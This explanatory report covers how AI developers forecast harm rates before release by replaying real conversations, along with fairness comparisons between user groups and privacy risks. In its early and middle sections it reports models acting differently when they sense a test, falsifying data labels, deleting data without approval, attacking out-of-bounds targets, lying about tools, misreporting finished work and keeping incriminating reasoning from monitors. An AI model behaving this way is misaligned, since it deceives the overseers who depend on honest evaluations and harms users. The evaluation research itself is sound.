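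A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. In tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend), GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that it was undergoing an alignment test 26.8 percent of the time. The rate was 1.2 percent in tests for reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) and 0.018 percent in real conversations.

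A model's awareness that it is being tested can make a good result hard to interpret. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning effort it used. OpenAI reports that Apollo concluded the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly for this reason and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

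The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may take risks it would avoid in real work. The UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack out-of-bounds targets in simulated security exercises, sometimes after correctly noticing flaws in the simulation. The institute could not yet tell how much noticing these flaws influenced Astra's behavior.

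### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation avoids most of these cues by replaying real conversations. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from the current model's recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model, which the company has not yet released, write the next reply under conditions as close to the product's as possible.
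3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Grade the replies with fixed instructions for each known kind of misbehavior. The share of replies flagged is the forecast of the harm rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

Based on GPT-5.4's replies in conversations from GPT-5.2's period, the forecast was 25.1 hateful outputs per 100,000 turns. The rate in deployment was 39.0, or 1.6 times the forecast, but the forecast correctly predicted a rise from GPT-5.2's rate of 17.8.

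Because the sample comes from the product's own users, the evaluator does not have to guess which topics matter or how common they are. The evaluator can also check the same replies for every category of harm. Both advantages depend on past conversations resembling future ones. People may use a more capable model differently, and a new feature or a major world event can change what they ask.

Each simulation covers only one new reply, in a conversation an older model helped shape. If a candidate model would draw a user into a delusion over 50 exchanges, the replay may not show it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Their graders label only the last reply and were not designed to capture harm that builds slowly, even in real conversations.

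The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four Thinking models, including about 200,000 from each of the three older ones (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2). Of the 20 categories, eleven concern unsafe content or conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine concern misaligned behavior, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished work. One of these nine covers evaluation awareness.

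### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories for each of three new models. Predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. The median error was 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7.

Some categories are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecaster who knows that invented facts are common and support for extremism is rare will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that every rate is the same as for GPT-5.2.

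Predicting changes in the rate is a harder test. Nine of the content categories also have challenging-prompt results, which allows 27 comparisons over the three releases. The measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these 13, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

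Extremism accounts for much of the gap. Challenging prompts on extremism drew no unsafe replies from any of the models, so they predicted neither a rise nor a fall for any of the three releases, and Williams and colleagues counted all three as wrong. The simulation got all three right, but if each simulation used about 200,000 conversations, those forecasts rested on only one to three flagged replies per model. With extremism excluded, the simulation was right on nine of ten large changes and the challenging prompts on seven.

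### What the researchers preregistered

Researchers preregister a study by recording their predictions and tests before they see the results, which stops them from choosing whichever analysis looks best. Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4:

- The simulation's forecasts would be more accurate than assuming GPT-5.2's rates.
- They would be more accurate than rates estimated from challenging prompts.
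- No new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003 percent or more.

The correlation of 0.91 and the counts of correct directions were not among these tests. Most of the data behind them come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were already in use when the researchers studied them.

For the first two hypotheses, the researchers scored each forecast by how likely it made the observed count. If graders flag K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the loss per reply is

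−[ K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p) ] / N,

and a lower loss is better. The test compares the average loss over all categories.

The researchers filed their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. No one on the team looked at the measured rates until the next day. The categories, hypotheses and tests stayed the same. In its summary, OpenAI correctly describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as preregistered, but the published results are based on the April 20 forecasts, which were filed after the release.

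After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes, both of which had favored the simulation. A calculation error had made the challenging-prompt estimates worse than they should have been. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look worse.

| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
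|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, after release but before seeing outcomes | Better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, corrected after seeing outcomes | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least this large if neither method were really better. The simulation did not show a reliable overall gain over the previous model's rates at any stage. Its advantage over challenging prompts was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in the final analysis, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

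Common categories make up most of the average loss. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the simulation's net disadvantage compared with the previous rates, while self-harm contributes almost nothing. The test is therefore a poor way to judge whether simulation works for the rare harms that people worry about most.

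The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior, which is consistent with the third hypothesis. To check the audit's sensitivity, the researchers applied it to a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking, and concluded that it would have revealed the problem before release. This check covered only one behavior, which was fairly common.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

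The table shows a selection of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
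| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, while a forecast based on the previous model's rate would have missed it. But the simulation underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so differences beyond sampling error had to come from the simulated setting. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed that software. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but the GPT-5.4 results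 cannot show that.

Changes in what users asked caused smaller errors. Weekly rates varied a good deal while each model was in use, so the researchers think using only the most recent weeks would have worked better than the longer period they used.

The simulation did best where rates changed most. It predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. However, a company deciding whether to release a model has only the forecasts and doesn't know which rates will change. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those rates moved in the predicted direction. The other three (harassment, invented facts and calculator hacking) rose when the forecast implied a fall.

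Comparing simulated rates with each other avoids some of these false signals. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which suggests almost no change. The apparent fall from 56.0 came from comparing GPT-5.2's measured rate with a simulated rate for GPT-5.4 that was too low. An evaluator could instead estimate the new model's rate by multiplying the old model's measured rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one. For harassment, this gives 54, much closer to the true 63.4. But the adjustment clearly helps in only four of the nine content categories with the necessary figures.

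### Evaluation awareness in replayed conversations

GPT-5.2 classified replayed ChatGPT conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1 versus 5.4 percent). Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.007 percent of replays and 0.018 percent of real conversations. It mentioned how someone would grade or oversee the reply in 0.076 percent of replays and 0.12 percent of real conversations. In traditional tests, the rate of reasoning about grading or oversight ranged from 0.84 to 76 percent.

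Replaying the work of agents is harder. Agents use tools that read or change files, and those files have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the coding agent Codex.

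The simulator needed a lot of material to be convincing. When a judge model compared real and simulated continuations side by side, it picked a basic simulator's version as the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the rate to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce.

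OpenAI later used the method for GPT-6 Astra, with less reassuring results on awareness. In 54,218 replayed Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same tasks and 0.76 percent in the original records. The judge picked Astra's simulated continuation in 42.6 percent of pairs. OpenAI considers this a better guide to realism than the awareness rates because several models had produced the original records.

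A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. The difference is too large to be chance, and it persisted when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. However, a model may have recognized other tests without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI also identified misbehavior by reading the models' reasoning, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behavior.

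### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside evaluators rarely have private conversations to replay, but they can use public ones. WildChat, for example, is a collection of conversations between visitors to the website Hugging Face and free chatbots that the Allen Institute for AI, a research organization, offered there. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), visitors had to agree twice to the collection and release of their chats.

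Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies. The resulting rates differed from the real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. If the true rate were 39 per 100,000, a 2.44-fold error would give an estimate of 16 or 95, and a 1.75-fold error would give 22 or 68. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

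This is a weak forecast by a company's standards, but it is more valuable to an outsider, who has no measured rate for the previous model. It can also detect behavior peculiar to a new model. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in actual use, although the WildChat conversations were two to three years old.

The substitute works worst for tasks where the model acts as an agent. Sheahan and Carroll identified six kinds of misbehavior tied to such tasks, including misreporting finished work and lying about tools. The average error for these was about 37 times as large as for the other kinds, though a few extreme misses can dominate such an average. WildChat has few conversations involving these tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

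Researchers can add other material to chat logs such as WildChat. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) combines WildChat with tool-use records from three public datasets, though not to estimate a harm rate. The tool-use records make up 8.7 percent of the mixture. To estimate a harm rate, researchers would need proportions that match real use, and only a company with real agent traffic could check that.

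**Grading without the model's reasoning.** OpenAI's graders read a model's full reasoning to look for misaligned behavior, but outsiders usually see only the reply. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for these categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll, who included two more models, found an increase from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The largest increase was in judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty, where errors became about three times as large. Concealed uncertainty is hard to detect from the reply alone because a reply can sound confident whether or not the model was uncertain.

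Anyone can replay WildChat with any model, so it allows comparisons between companies that private data do not. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 out of 55 pairs. Everyday failures may therefore predict how a model behaves in extreme situations. Sheahan and Carroll also consider a less exciting explanation, that common failures largely determine Petri's scores too. The results are not strictly harm rates, because GPT-5.4 had no fixed definition of misaligned. It may also have favored models from its own company, OpenAI. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but this doesn't rule out favoritism because o3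 is also an OpenAI model.

Other studies of WildChat point to problems that an evaluator would have to correct:

- The largest public release runs to July 2025 but leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). These are probably the conversations in which some harms are most common.
- The later part of that release has huge spikes in activity that do not look like people chatting. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) therefore uses only data from before September 2024, which gives up the most recent year.
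- Automated programs sent large families of nearly identical prompts. Each family acts as a cluster and says little about ordinary users.
- A few people account for many of the conversations. In one subset that *RAW* (2026) examines, allowing for repeat users made standard errors 6.55 times as large. That is a design effect of 43, so 100,000 conversations with the same pattern would be worth about 2,300 independent ones.

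The validation covers only OpenAI's models. WildChat's users were talking to older OpenAI models, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether the data predict the behavior of other companies' products equally well. Those companies could check by comparing WildChat results with results from their own traffic, and they could publish the size of the errors.

### What replaying private conversations exposes

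The published forecasts reveal little about individuals because Williams and colleagues released only overall rates and statistical comparisons. The remaining privacy risk comes from storing and reading the conversations.

Replaying a conversation creates new records, because the company keeps a copy for the test and adds a reply that the user never saw. If the user described a divorce, the new reply will probably discuss it too. Deleting the original conversation does not protect the user unless the company also deletes the copy and the new reply.

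Even after redaction, a detailed story can identify someone without naming them. The candidate model, the audit and the graders all process the text. The forecast doesn't require anyone to read it, but someone still has to check that the graders are accurate. The users had agreed only to a general setting that lets OpenAI use their data to improve its models, not to a particular test.

Replaying agent conversations exposes more user data because a realistic tool simulator needs so much context. OpenAI's simulator drew on the user's code and on tool responses from other conversations. In the published tests, this data belonged to OpenAI employees. With outside customers, one customer's files could shape the simulated responses in another customer's replay, and the test records would then mix both customers' data.

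If a company replays conversations only on its own models, the text at least stays inside the company. But a matrix test across companies would require giving the text to each competitor. Sheahan and Carroll note that AI companies usually cannot share private conversations even with researchers.

WildChat's users agreed to have their chats published, and anyone can read them. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) notes that the chats often contain private or identifiable information. The researchers also linked chats from different internet addresses that they suspected came from the same person. They plan to release only conversation IDs and their own labels, so anyone who wants the text must get it from the official dataset, where users can still have their chats removed.

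## Comparing harm rates between groups of users

A model that produces 39 hateful outputs per 100,000 turns overall might produce them at the same rate for every group of users, or twice as often for one group as for another. To compare groups, an evaluator has to know which group each user belongs to, and AI companies usually don't have this information.

### Where group labels come from

NCES records which students belong to the groups the law requires it to report on, but the U.S. Code lets it collect only information directly related to measuring achievement and presenting the results fairly. According to NCES's *Student Groups*, school records show which students have disabilities, are learning English or are economically disadvantaged. Students themselves report the number of books at home and, from eighth grade, their parents' education. NAEP doesn't ask fourth-graders about their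 parents' education because their answers in earlier studies varied widely and many chose "I don't know".

Even official labels can change meaning. NAEP used to identify poor students by their eligibility for free or reduced-price school lunches. A 2010 law then let some schools serve free meals to everyone without collecting applications. NAEP later switched to each state's definition of economic disadvantage, so some of the change in the measured gap between poor and other students could come from the new definition.

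AI companies have no school records to draw on. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down ChatGPT use by self-reported age and, because the company does not collect users' gender, by whether their first names are typically masculine or feminine. A company that wants more labels can ask its users, link their accounts to outside records, or infer the labels from data it already has.

Asking users which group they belong to is the most direct method, but few may answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has race and ethnicity data for only about 6 percent of its US members, from a voluntary survey. The members who answered may also differ from those who didn't. The researchers tried to correct for this statistically, and the corrected estimates showed the right direction of bias but not a reliable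 size. Asking also adds a sensitive fact to the account of everyone who answers.

Inferring which group users belong to covers more people and doesn't require asking them. Chatterji and colleagues looked up the first names of about 1.1 million ChatGPT users in public lists of names and genders. They labeled a name "unknown" if it was missing or ambiguous, or if the lists conflicted significantly. The share of unknown names varies by country. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) leaves out of its comparison by name any country where the company can classify fewer than half of active users' names. It also assigns each user the language that appears in the largest share of their messages. Inferred labels are new personal data, and users can't correct labels they don't know about.

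LinkedIn's system avoids assigning anyone a race. It uses a member's surname and location, together with census tables, to calculate the probability that the member belongs to each of six racial and ethnic categories. A member with a 70 percent probability of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a person in that group's average:

group average = sum of (probability × result) / sum of probabilities.

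One team holds the probabilities, and another holds the results of the AI system under test. Encryption lets them match members and add up the weighted results without either team seeing the other's individual records. They decrypt only the group totals, then delete the member-level data. An AI company could calculate group harm rates the same way.

### Linking ChatGPT use to employment records

Chatterji and colleagues used outside records to study how people in different occupations use ChatGPT. Their procedure had several steps:

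1. A vendor obtained employment and education data from public sources for about 130,000 users. The data covered industry, occupation, seniority, company size and highest degree.
2. Software removed identifying information from the users' messages, and language models sorted the messages into categories. No researcher read them.
3. The vendor's data and OpenAI's usage data met only in a "data clean room", a restricted computing environment that runs approved calculations on both datasets without letting either party view or export the other's records.
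4. Before each query that used the outside data, a committee of six coauthors had to approve it. The data partner then reviewed the code.
5. The partner approved only code that returned results for groups of at least 100 users. If the sample had 99 anesthesiologists, the output would suppress them or merge them into a broader category such as medical professionals.
6. The vendor deleted the employment data when the study ended.

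The researchers never had direct access to individual employment records, but ChatGPT accounts still had to be linked to employment histories for a time. The vendor had data for only some users, and Chatterji and colleagues caution that the results may not represent everyone. People with a public employment history are probably more likely to have professional jobs.

An evaluator could use the same procedure to compare harm rates by replacing the message categories with harm labels. The 100-user minimum would limit what the results reveal about small groups but would not make the rates precise. The larger of the two message samples had about 12 messages per user, so 100 users would supply about 1,200 messages. At a rate of 39 hateful outputs per 100,000 turns, the expected number of hateful outputs in those 1,200 messages is about 0.5.

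### What wrong labels do to a comparison

Random labeling errors make groups look more alike. Suppose two groups of equal size have true harm rates of 39 and 78 per 100,000, and 10 percent of the people labeled as belonging to each group really belong to the other. The measured rates are

0.9 × 39 + 0.1 × 78 = 43 and 0.9 × 78 + 0.1 × 39 = 74.

The gap shrinks from 39 to 31, and detecting the smaller gap takes about 1.6 times as many turns. If 20 percent of the labels are wrong, the gap shrinks to 23.

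Using probabilities instead of labels can shrink the measured gap further. Suppose half of users have an 80 percent probability of belonging to the higher-rate group and the other half have a 20 percent probability. Assigning each user to the more likely group gives a gap of 23. LinkedIn's formula gives a gap of 14, because every user counts partly toward both groups.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) proves that the weighted formula has no bias in large samples if the outcome is unrelated to group membership among people with the same proxy information, such as the same surname and location. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the formula is therefore biased whenever a system treats people differently because of their race, which is the case an audit most needs to detect.

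If the harm rate instead depends only on a user's true group, fitting a straight line to harm rates against probabilities recovers the full gap. In the example, the rate rises from 46.8 to 70.2 as the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which implies a difference of 39 between probabilities of 0 and 1. But an analyst without any true labels can't tell which assumption holds.

Labeling errors can also exaggerate a gap if they are related to the outcome. Chen and colleagues give an example with two neighborhoods of 100 people. The rich one has 70 members of group a and 30 of group b, and a lender approves everyone's loan. The poor one has 30 members of group a and 70 of group b, and the lender approves nobody's. The true approval rates are 70 percent for group a and 30 percent for group b, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who assigns everyone to their neighborhood's majority group would estimate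 rates of 100 percent and zero, a gap of 100 points.

An AI company would risk the same mistake if it guessed users' ages from their conversations. Suppose it labels everyone who writes about school and loneliness as a teenager. If the model handles those topics badly, the company will conclude that the problem mainly affects teenagers, even if adults who write about the same topics get equally bad replies.

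Comparing inferred labels with true ones for a sample of users is therefore essential. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) makes this check on a public income dataset, using a proxy based on features such as occupation and relationship status. In the comparison the proxy could estimate best, the estimated difference was 0.034, close to the true 0.028, but its standard error was 0.017. The paper presents the check as a caution that a ready-made proxy may not meet the method's assumptions.

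### Why 62 turns are not enough

NAEP's minimum of 62 students is meant to detect differences of half a standard deviation in average scores. At a rate of 39 hateful outputs per 100,000 turns, a sample of 62 turns would contain 0.02 hateful outputs on average.

The half-standard-deviation target is also unsuitable for a rare harm. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is √(p(1 − p)), which is about 2 percentage points at this rate. A group would differ from the average by half a standard deviation only if its rate were about 1,030 per 100,000, which is 26 times the average.

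A more useful target is to detect a doubling. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ with the usual 5 percent test, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

turns. The table uses the rates that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 Thinking as the lower rate in each comparison. The last column applies if the evaluator reads several turns from each user and the design effect is 2.

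| Difference to detect, per 100,000 turns | Turns per group | With a design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, 110 against 220 | 21,000 | 43,000 |
| Hate, 39 against 78 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Hate, 39 against 58.5 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Self-harm, 3.7 against 7.4 | 640,000 | 1.3 million |

Williams and colleagues could have tested for a doubling in hateful outputs in each of 11 equal-sized groups if they had taken one turn from each of their roughly 700,000 conversations and had a label for every user. A group that made up 1 percent of the sample would have supplied only 7,000 turns, with about three hateful outputs. If only 6 percent of users had labels, as at LinkedIn, all the labeled groups together would have supplied 42,000 turns, too few to test even one group.

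Testing many groups requires still larger samples. An evaluator who compares ten groups with everyone else on 20 kinds of harm makes 200 comparisons, and about ten will look significant by chance even if harm rates are the same for every group. A stricter threshold that keeps the chance of any false finding at 5 percent raises the sample needed to compare rates of hateful outputs from 60,000 turns per group to about 156,000.

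Oversampling can provide enough turns from a small group, but the sampler has to know who belongs to the group before drawing the sample. NAEP gets around this by oversampling schools with many students from the group, and an AI company could oversample a country or product with many users from the group. Members of a small group also give up more privacy. Reading one turn from each of 60,000 users in a group would involve 0.6 percent of a group of 10 million people, but 60 percent of a group of 100,000.

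### Borrowing strength from other groups

Small-area estimation is a family of statistical methods for groups with too little data of their own. The model called Fay–Herriot combines a group's direct estimate with a prediction based on other information:

estimate = w × direct estimate + (1 − w) × prediction,

w = variance of true rates around the prediction / (that variance + sampling variance of the direct estimate).

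The noisier the group's own data, the more the estimate relies on the prediction.

Yavuz and Grekov (2026), in *An Appraisal of Small Area Estimation Methods*, tested whether these methods could give reliable NAEP results for groups with fewer than 62 students. They used 2019 eighth-grade mathematics scores for Black students in Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Virginia. They treated each state's full sample as the whole population, drew many small samples from it, and compared the estimates with NAEP's published averages. They used the error of an ordinary estimate from 62 students as the benchmark.

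The sample sizes reflected a real shortfall in 2019, when eleven states missed the minimum for Black students. The median sample in those states was 43 students, and the smallest was 20. With 43 students, the small-area estimates were more accurate than the benchmark in about 94 percent of comparisons, and 13 of the 16 models outperformed it in every state. The best model combined Fay–Herriot with a machine-learning method and used scores from the previous NAEP as a predictor. Its average errors were about 0.4 to 2.2 points, compared with 3.0 to 5.3 for the benchmark. With 20 students, the models still outperformed the benchmark. With ten, several were still more accurate, but some were no longer more reliable.

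The same approach could help with harm rates, but it might hide the differences an evaluator is looking for. Suppose a group supplies 8,000 turns, six of them harmful. The direct estimate is 75 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 31. The predicted rate, based on the group's usual topics and its rate in the previous quarter, is 42 per 100,000, and true rates typically fall within 15 of such predictions (one standard deviation). The weight w on the direct estimate is 15² / (15² + 31²), or about 0.19, so the combined estimate is 48.

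If the group's true rate is about 42, this is a large improvement. If it is 78, the method's estimates will average about 49, making a serious problem look slight. The risk is greatest for groups whose experience differs from the pattern in the other groups' data. Past results are also less reliable as a guide for AI than for schools, because a new model can suddenly treat a group differently. Yavuz and Grekov recommend using direct estimates whenever samples are large enough.

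### Different requests or different answers

A real gap in harm rates between two groups can arise because they ask for different things or because the model responds differently to the same request. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT users with typically feminine names were more likely to ask for writing and practical guidance, while those with typically masculine names were more likely to ask for technical help, information, and images or other media.

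Standardization separates the two causes by calculating what the groups' rates would be if both made the same mix of requests. Suppose there are only two kinds of request, everyday and sensitive:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that are sensitive | 10% | 20% |
| Harm rate for everyday requests, per 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Harm rate for sensitive requests, per 100,000 | 300 | 350 |
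| Overall harm rate, per 100,000 | 39 | 78 |

If group B made the same mix of requests as group A, its rate would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 350 = 44. By this calculation, different requests account for 34 points of the 39-point gap and different answers account for the other 5. If both groups had group B's mix instead, group A's rate would be 68, and different answers would account for 10 points. Both calculations are valid, so whoever publishes the result should state which mix they used. The mix of requests from all users is a natural choice.

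The evaluator should also publish the unadjusted rates, because users in group B receive twice as many harmful outputs, whatever the cause. The breakdown helps identify a remedy. In this example, improving answers to all users' sensitive requests would help group B far more than equal treatment alone.

The categories also have to be narrow enough that both groups make similar requests within each one. If group B's sensitive requests are more often about suicide and group A's are more often about divorce, some of the five-point difference may still come from what the groups ask about. But narrower categories contain fewer turns. Even with only two categories, distinguishing a rate of 350 from 300 takes about 200,000 sensitive turns from each group. Only a tenth of group A's turns are sensitive, so the evaluator would need 2 million random turns from that group, or a classifier to pick out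 the sensitive ones.

### Changing only the user in paired prompts

An evaluator can test for different treatment by sending a model the same request several times and changing only what the model knows about the user. This exposes no private user data if the requests are invented or public. It also takes far fewer replies, because the evaluator can choose difficult requests. If the model fails on 10 percent of requests from one kind of user and 15 percent from another, about 680 replies for each kind of user give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

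In an early large study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's models answer the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations as if the user had a different name. A language model then judged whether the difference between two replies reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Such pairs sometimes occur by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reverse cases, in which John gets nursing and Mary gets medicine.

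The net rate for gender was below 0.1 percent of pairs on random English prompts. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it exceeded 2 percent for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo but was below 1 percent for the other models. The quality of replies did not differ significantly by gender or race. Ratings by humans, who saw only public conversations, closely matched the language model's ratings on gender but matched less closely on race, so the results on race are less certain.

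This kind of harm would not show up in an ordinary harm rate, because suggesting nursing is harmless in itself and the stereotype appears only when someone compares the replies. Changing the name also leaves out much of what distinguishes real groups. Eloundou and colleagues note that their method misses differences in writing style and the topics people raise.

Later studies give the model more information about the user. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) sent 97 questions from an online eating-disorder forum to three open-weight models. They sent each model every question 17 times, once without a user biography and 16 times with different ones. Each biography gave two of three attributes (race, gender and body mass index), and 70 percent also mentioned an eating disorder or a similar sign of vulnerability. Claude rated the replies for seven kinds of risk, such as encouraging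 disordered behavior.

Safety scores differed significantly by race, gender and especially body size. The pattern fit a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin, white women, so other people could get less protective answers. An explicit sign of vulnerability raised the scores by 10 to 14 percentage points. High-risk replies were about twice as common when the model received no biography, although many of the questions contained slang or other hints of an eating disorder. Testing with prompts alone may therefore overstate the risk in a product that keeps information about its users, at least for this kind of harm.

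Other researchers add only a short description of the user. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) inserted phrases such as "As a woman" into illicit requests and compared how often the replies were safe. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) gave each task eight versions that varied the user's age, gender and nationality.

Evaluators need to apply the same harm definition to every version of an answer and compare the harm rates, instead of counting every difference as unfair, because a different answer isn't necessarily worse. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that in some applications, Llama3 and Qwen3 changed their answers to at least half of the questions depending on characteristics such as the user's age or religion. In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave minors simpler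 explanations of US border security, which may be good teaching. In one case, it compared border documents to a library card.

Few real users begin a request by stating their race or education, so these tests may also measure a model's reaction to an unusual announcement. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier tests in which three models were less accurate and truthful when a biography described the user as less educated, less fluent in English or from certain countries. Its own experiments test whether these differences persist when dialect alone signals the user's identity. Dialect is harder to isolate than a biography because it changes the wording of the request, and Angell and colleagues found that wording alone can have a large effect. An evaluator would therefore need many wordings in each dialect to separate the dialect's effect from that of a particular phrase.

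## Minimum group sizes, automated summaries and what they can leak

Breaking a harm rate down by age, occupation or region produces smaller groups, and a figure about a small group can reveal something about the people in it. A company can withhold results for groups below a minimum size. It can also have a language model replace each conversation with a short summary that leaves out personal details. Each safeguard protects privacy in only part of the process that turns stored conversations into published figures.

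### From storage to publication

Suppose a 47-year-old woman who owns the only bakery in a town of 20,000 people asks a chatbot whether to declare bankruptcy, and mentions that she has stopped sleeping. The chatbot suggests hiding money from her creditors, which meets the company's definition of a harmful output. The table shows what happens to her conversation next.

| Stage | What happens | Sense of exposure | Safeguards | What they leave open |
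|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | The company saves the conversation, linked to her account | Held | Deletion schedules; limits on which staff can open it | The record exists whether or not a survey selects it |
| Machine reading | A language model labels or summarizes it | Read | Sampling; removing names beforehand | The model processes her story, and the company now holds a label or summary too |
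| Human reading | Someone may read it to check the labels or investigate misuse | Read | Access limits; redaction; consent | A reader may recognize her from the story |
| Aggregation | The company adds her label to a total, or groups her summary with similar ones | Learned from publication | Minimum group sizes | Outsiders can subtract one total from another |
| Publication | Outsiders see the totals or descriptions | Learned from publication | Review before release | The company cannot recall copies |

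A minimum group size does not protect privacy in the first three stages. The published figures may reveal nothing about the baker even though the company holds her conversation and a model and an employee have read it.

Human reading of conversations is hard to eliminate. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. People still read 200 conversations to check that the system's summaries were accurate, half chosen at random and half flagged by safety software.

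### Why a conversation identifies a person

Identifying someone from a record takes a combination of details that few people share and another source that links those details to a name. A student's test answers can supply the combination but not the link. Twenty-four questions with four choices each allow about 280 trillion patterns of answers, which makes many students' patterns unique, but nobody outside the testing program has a list of names and answers to compare them with.

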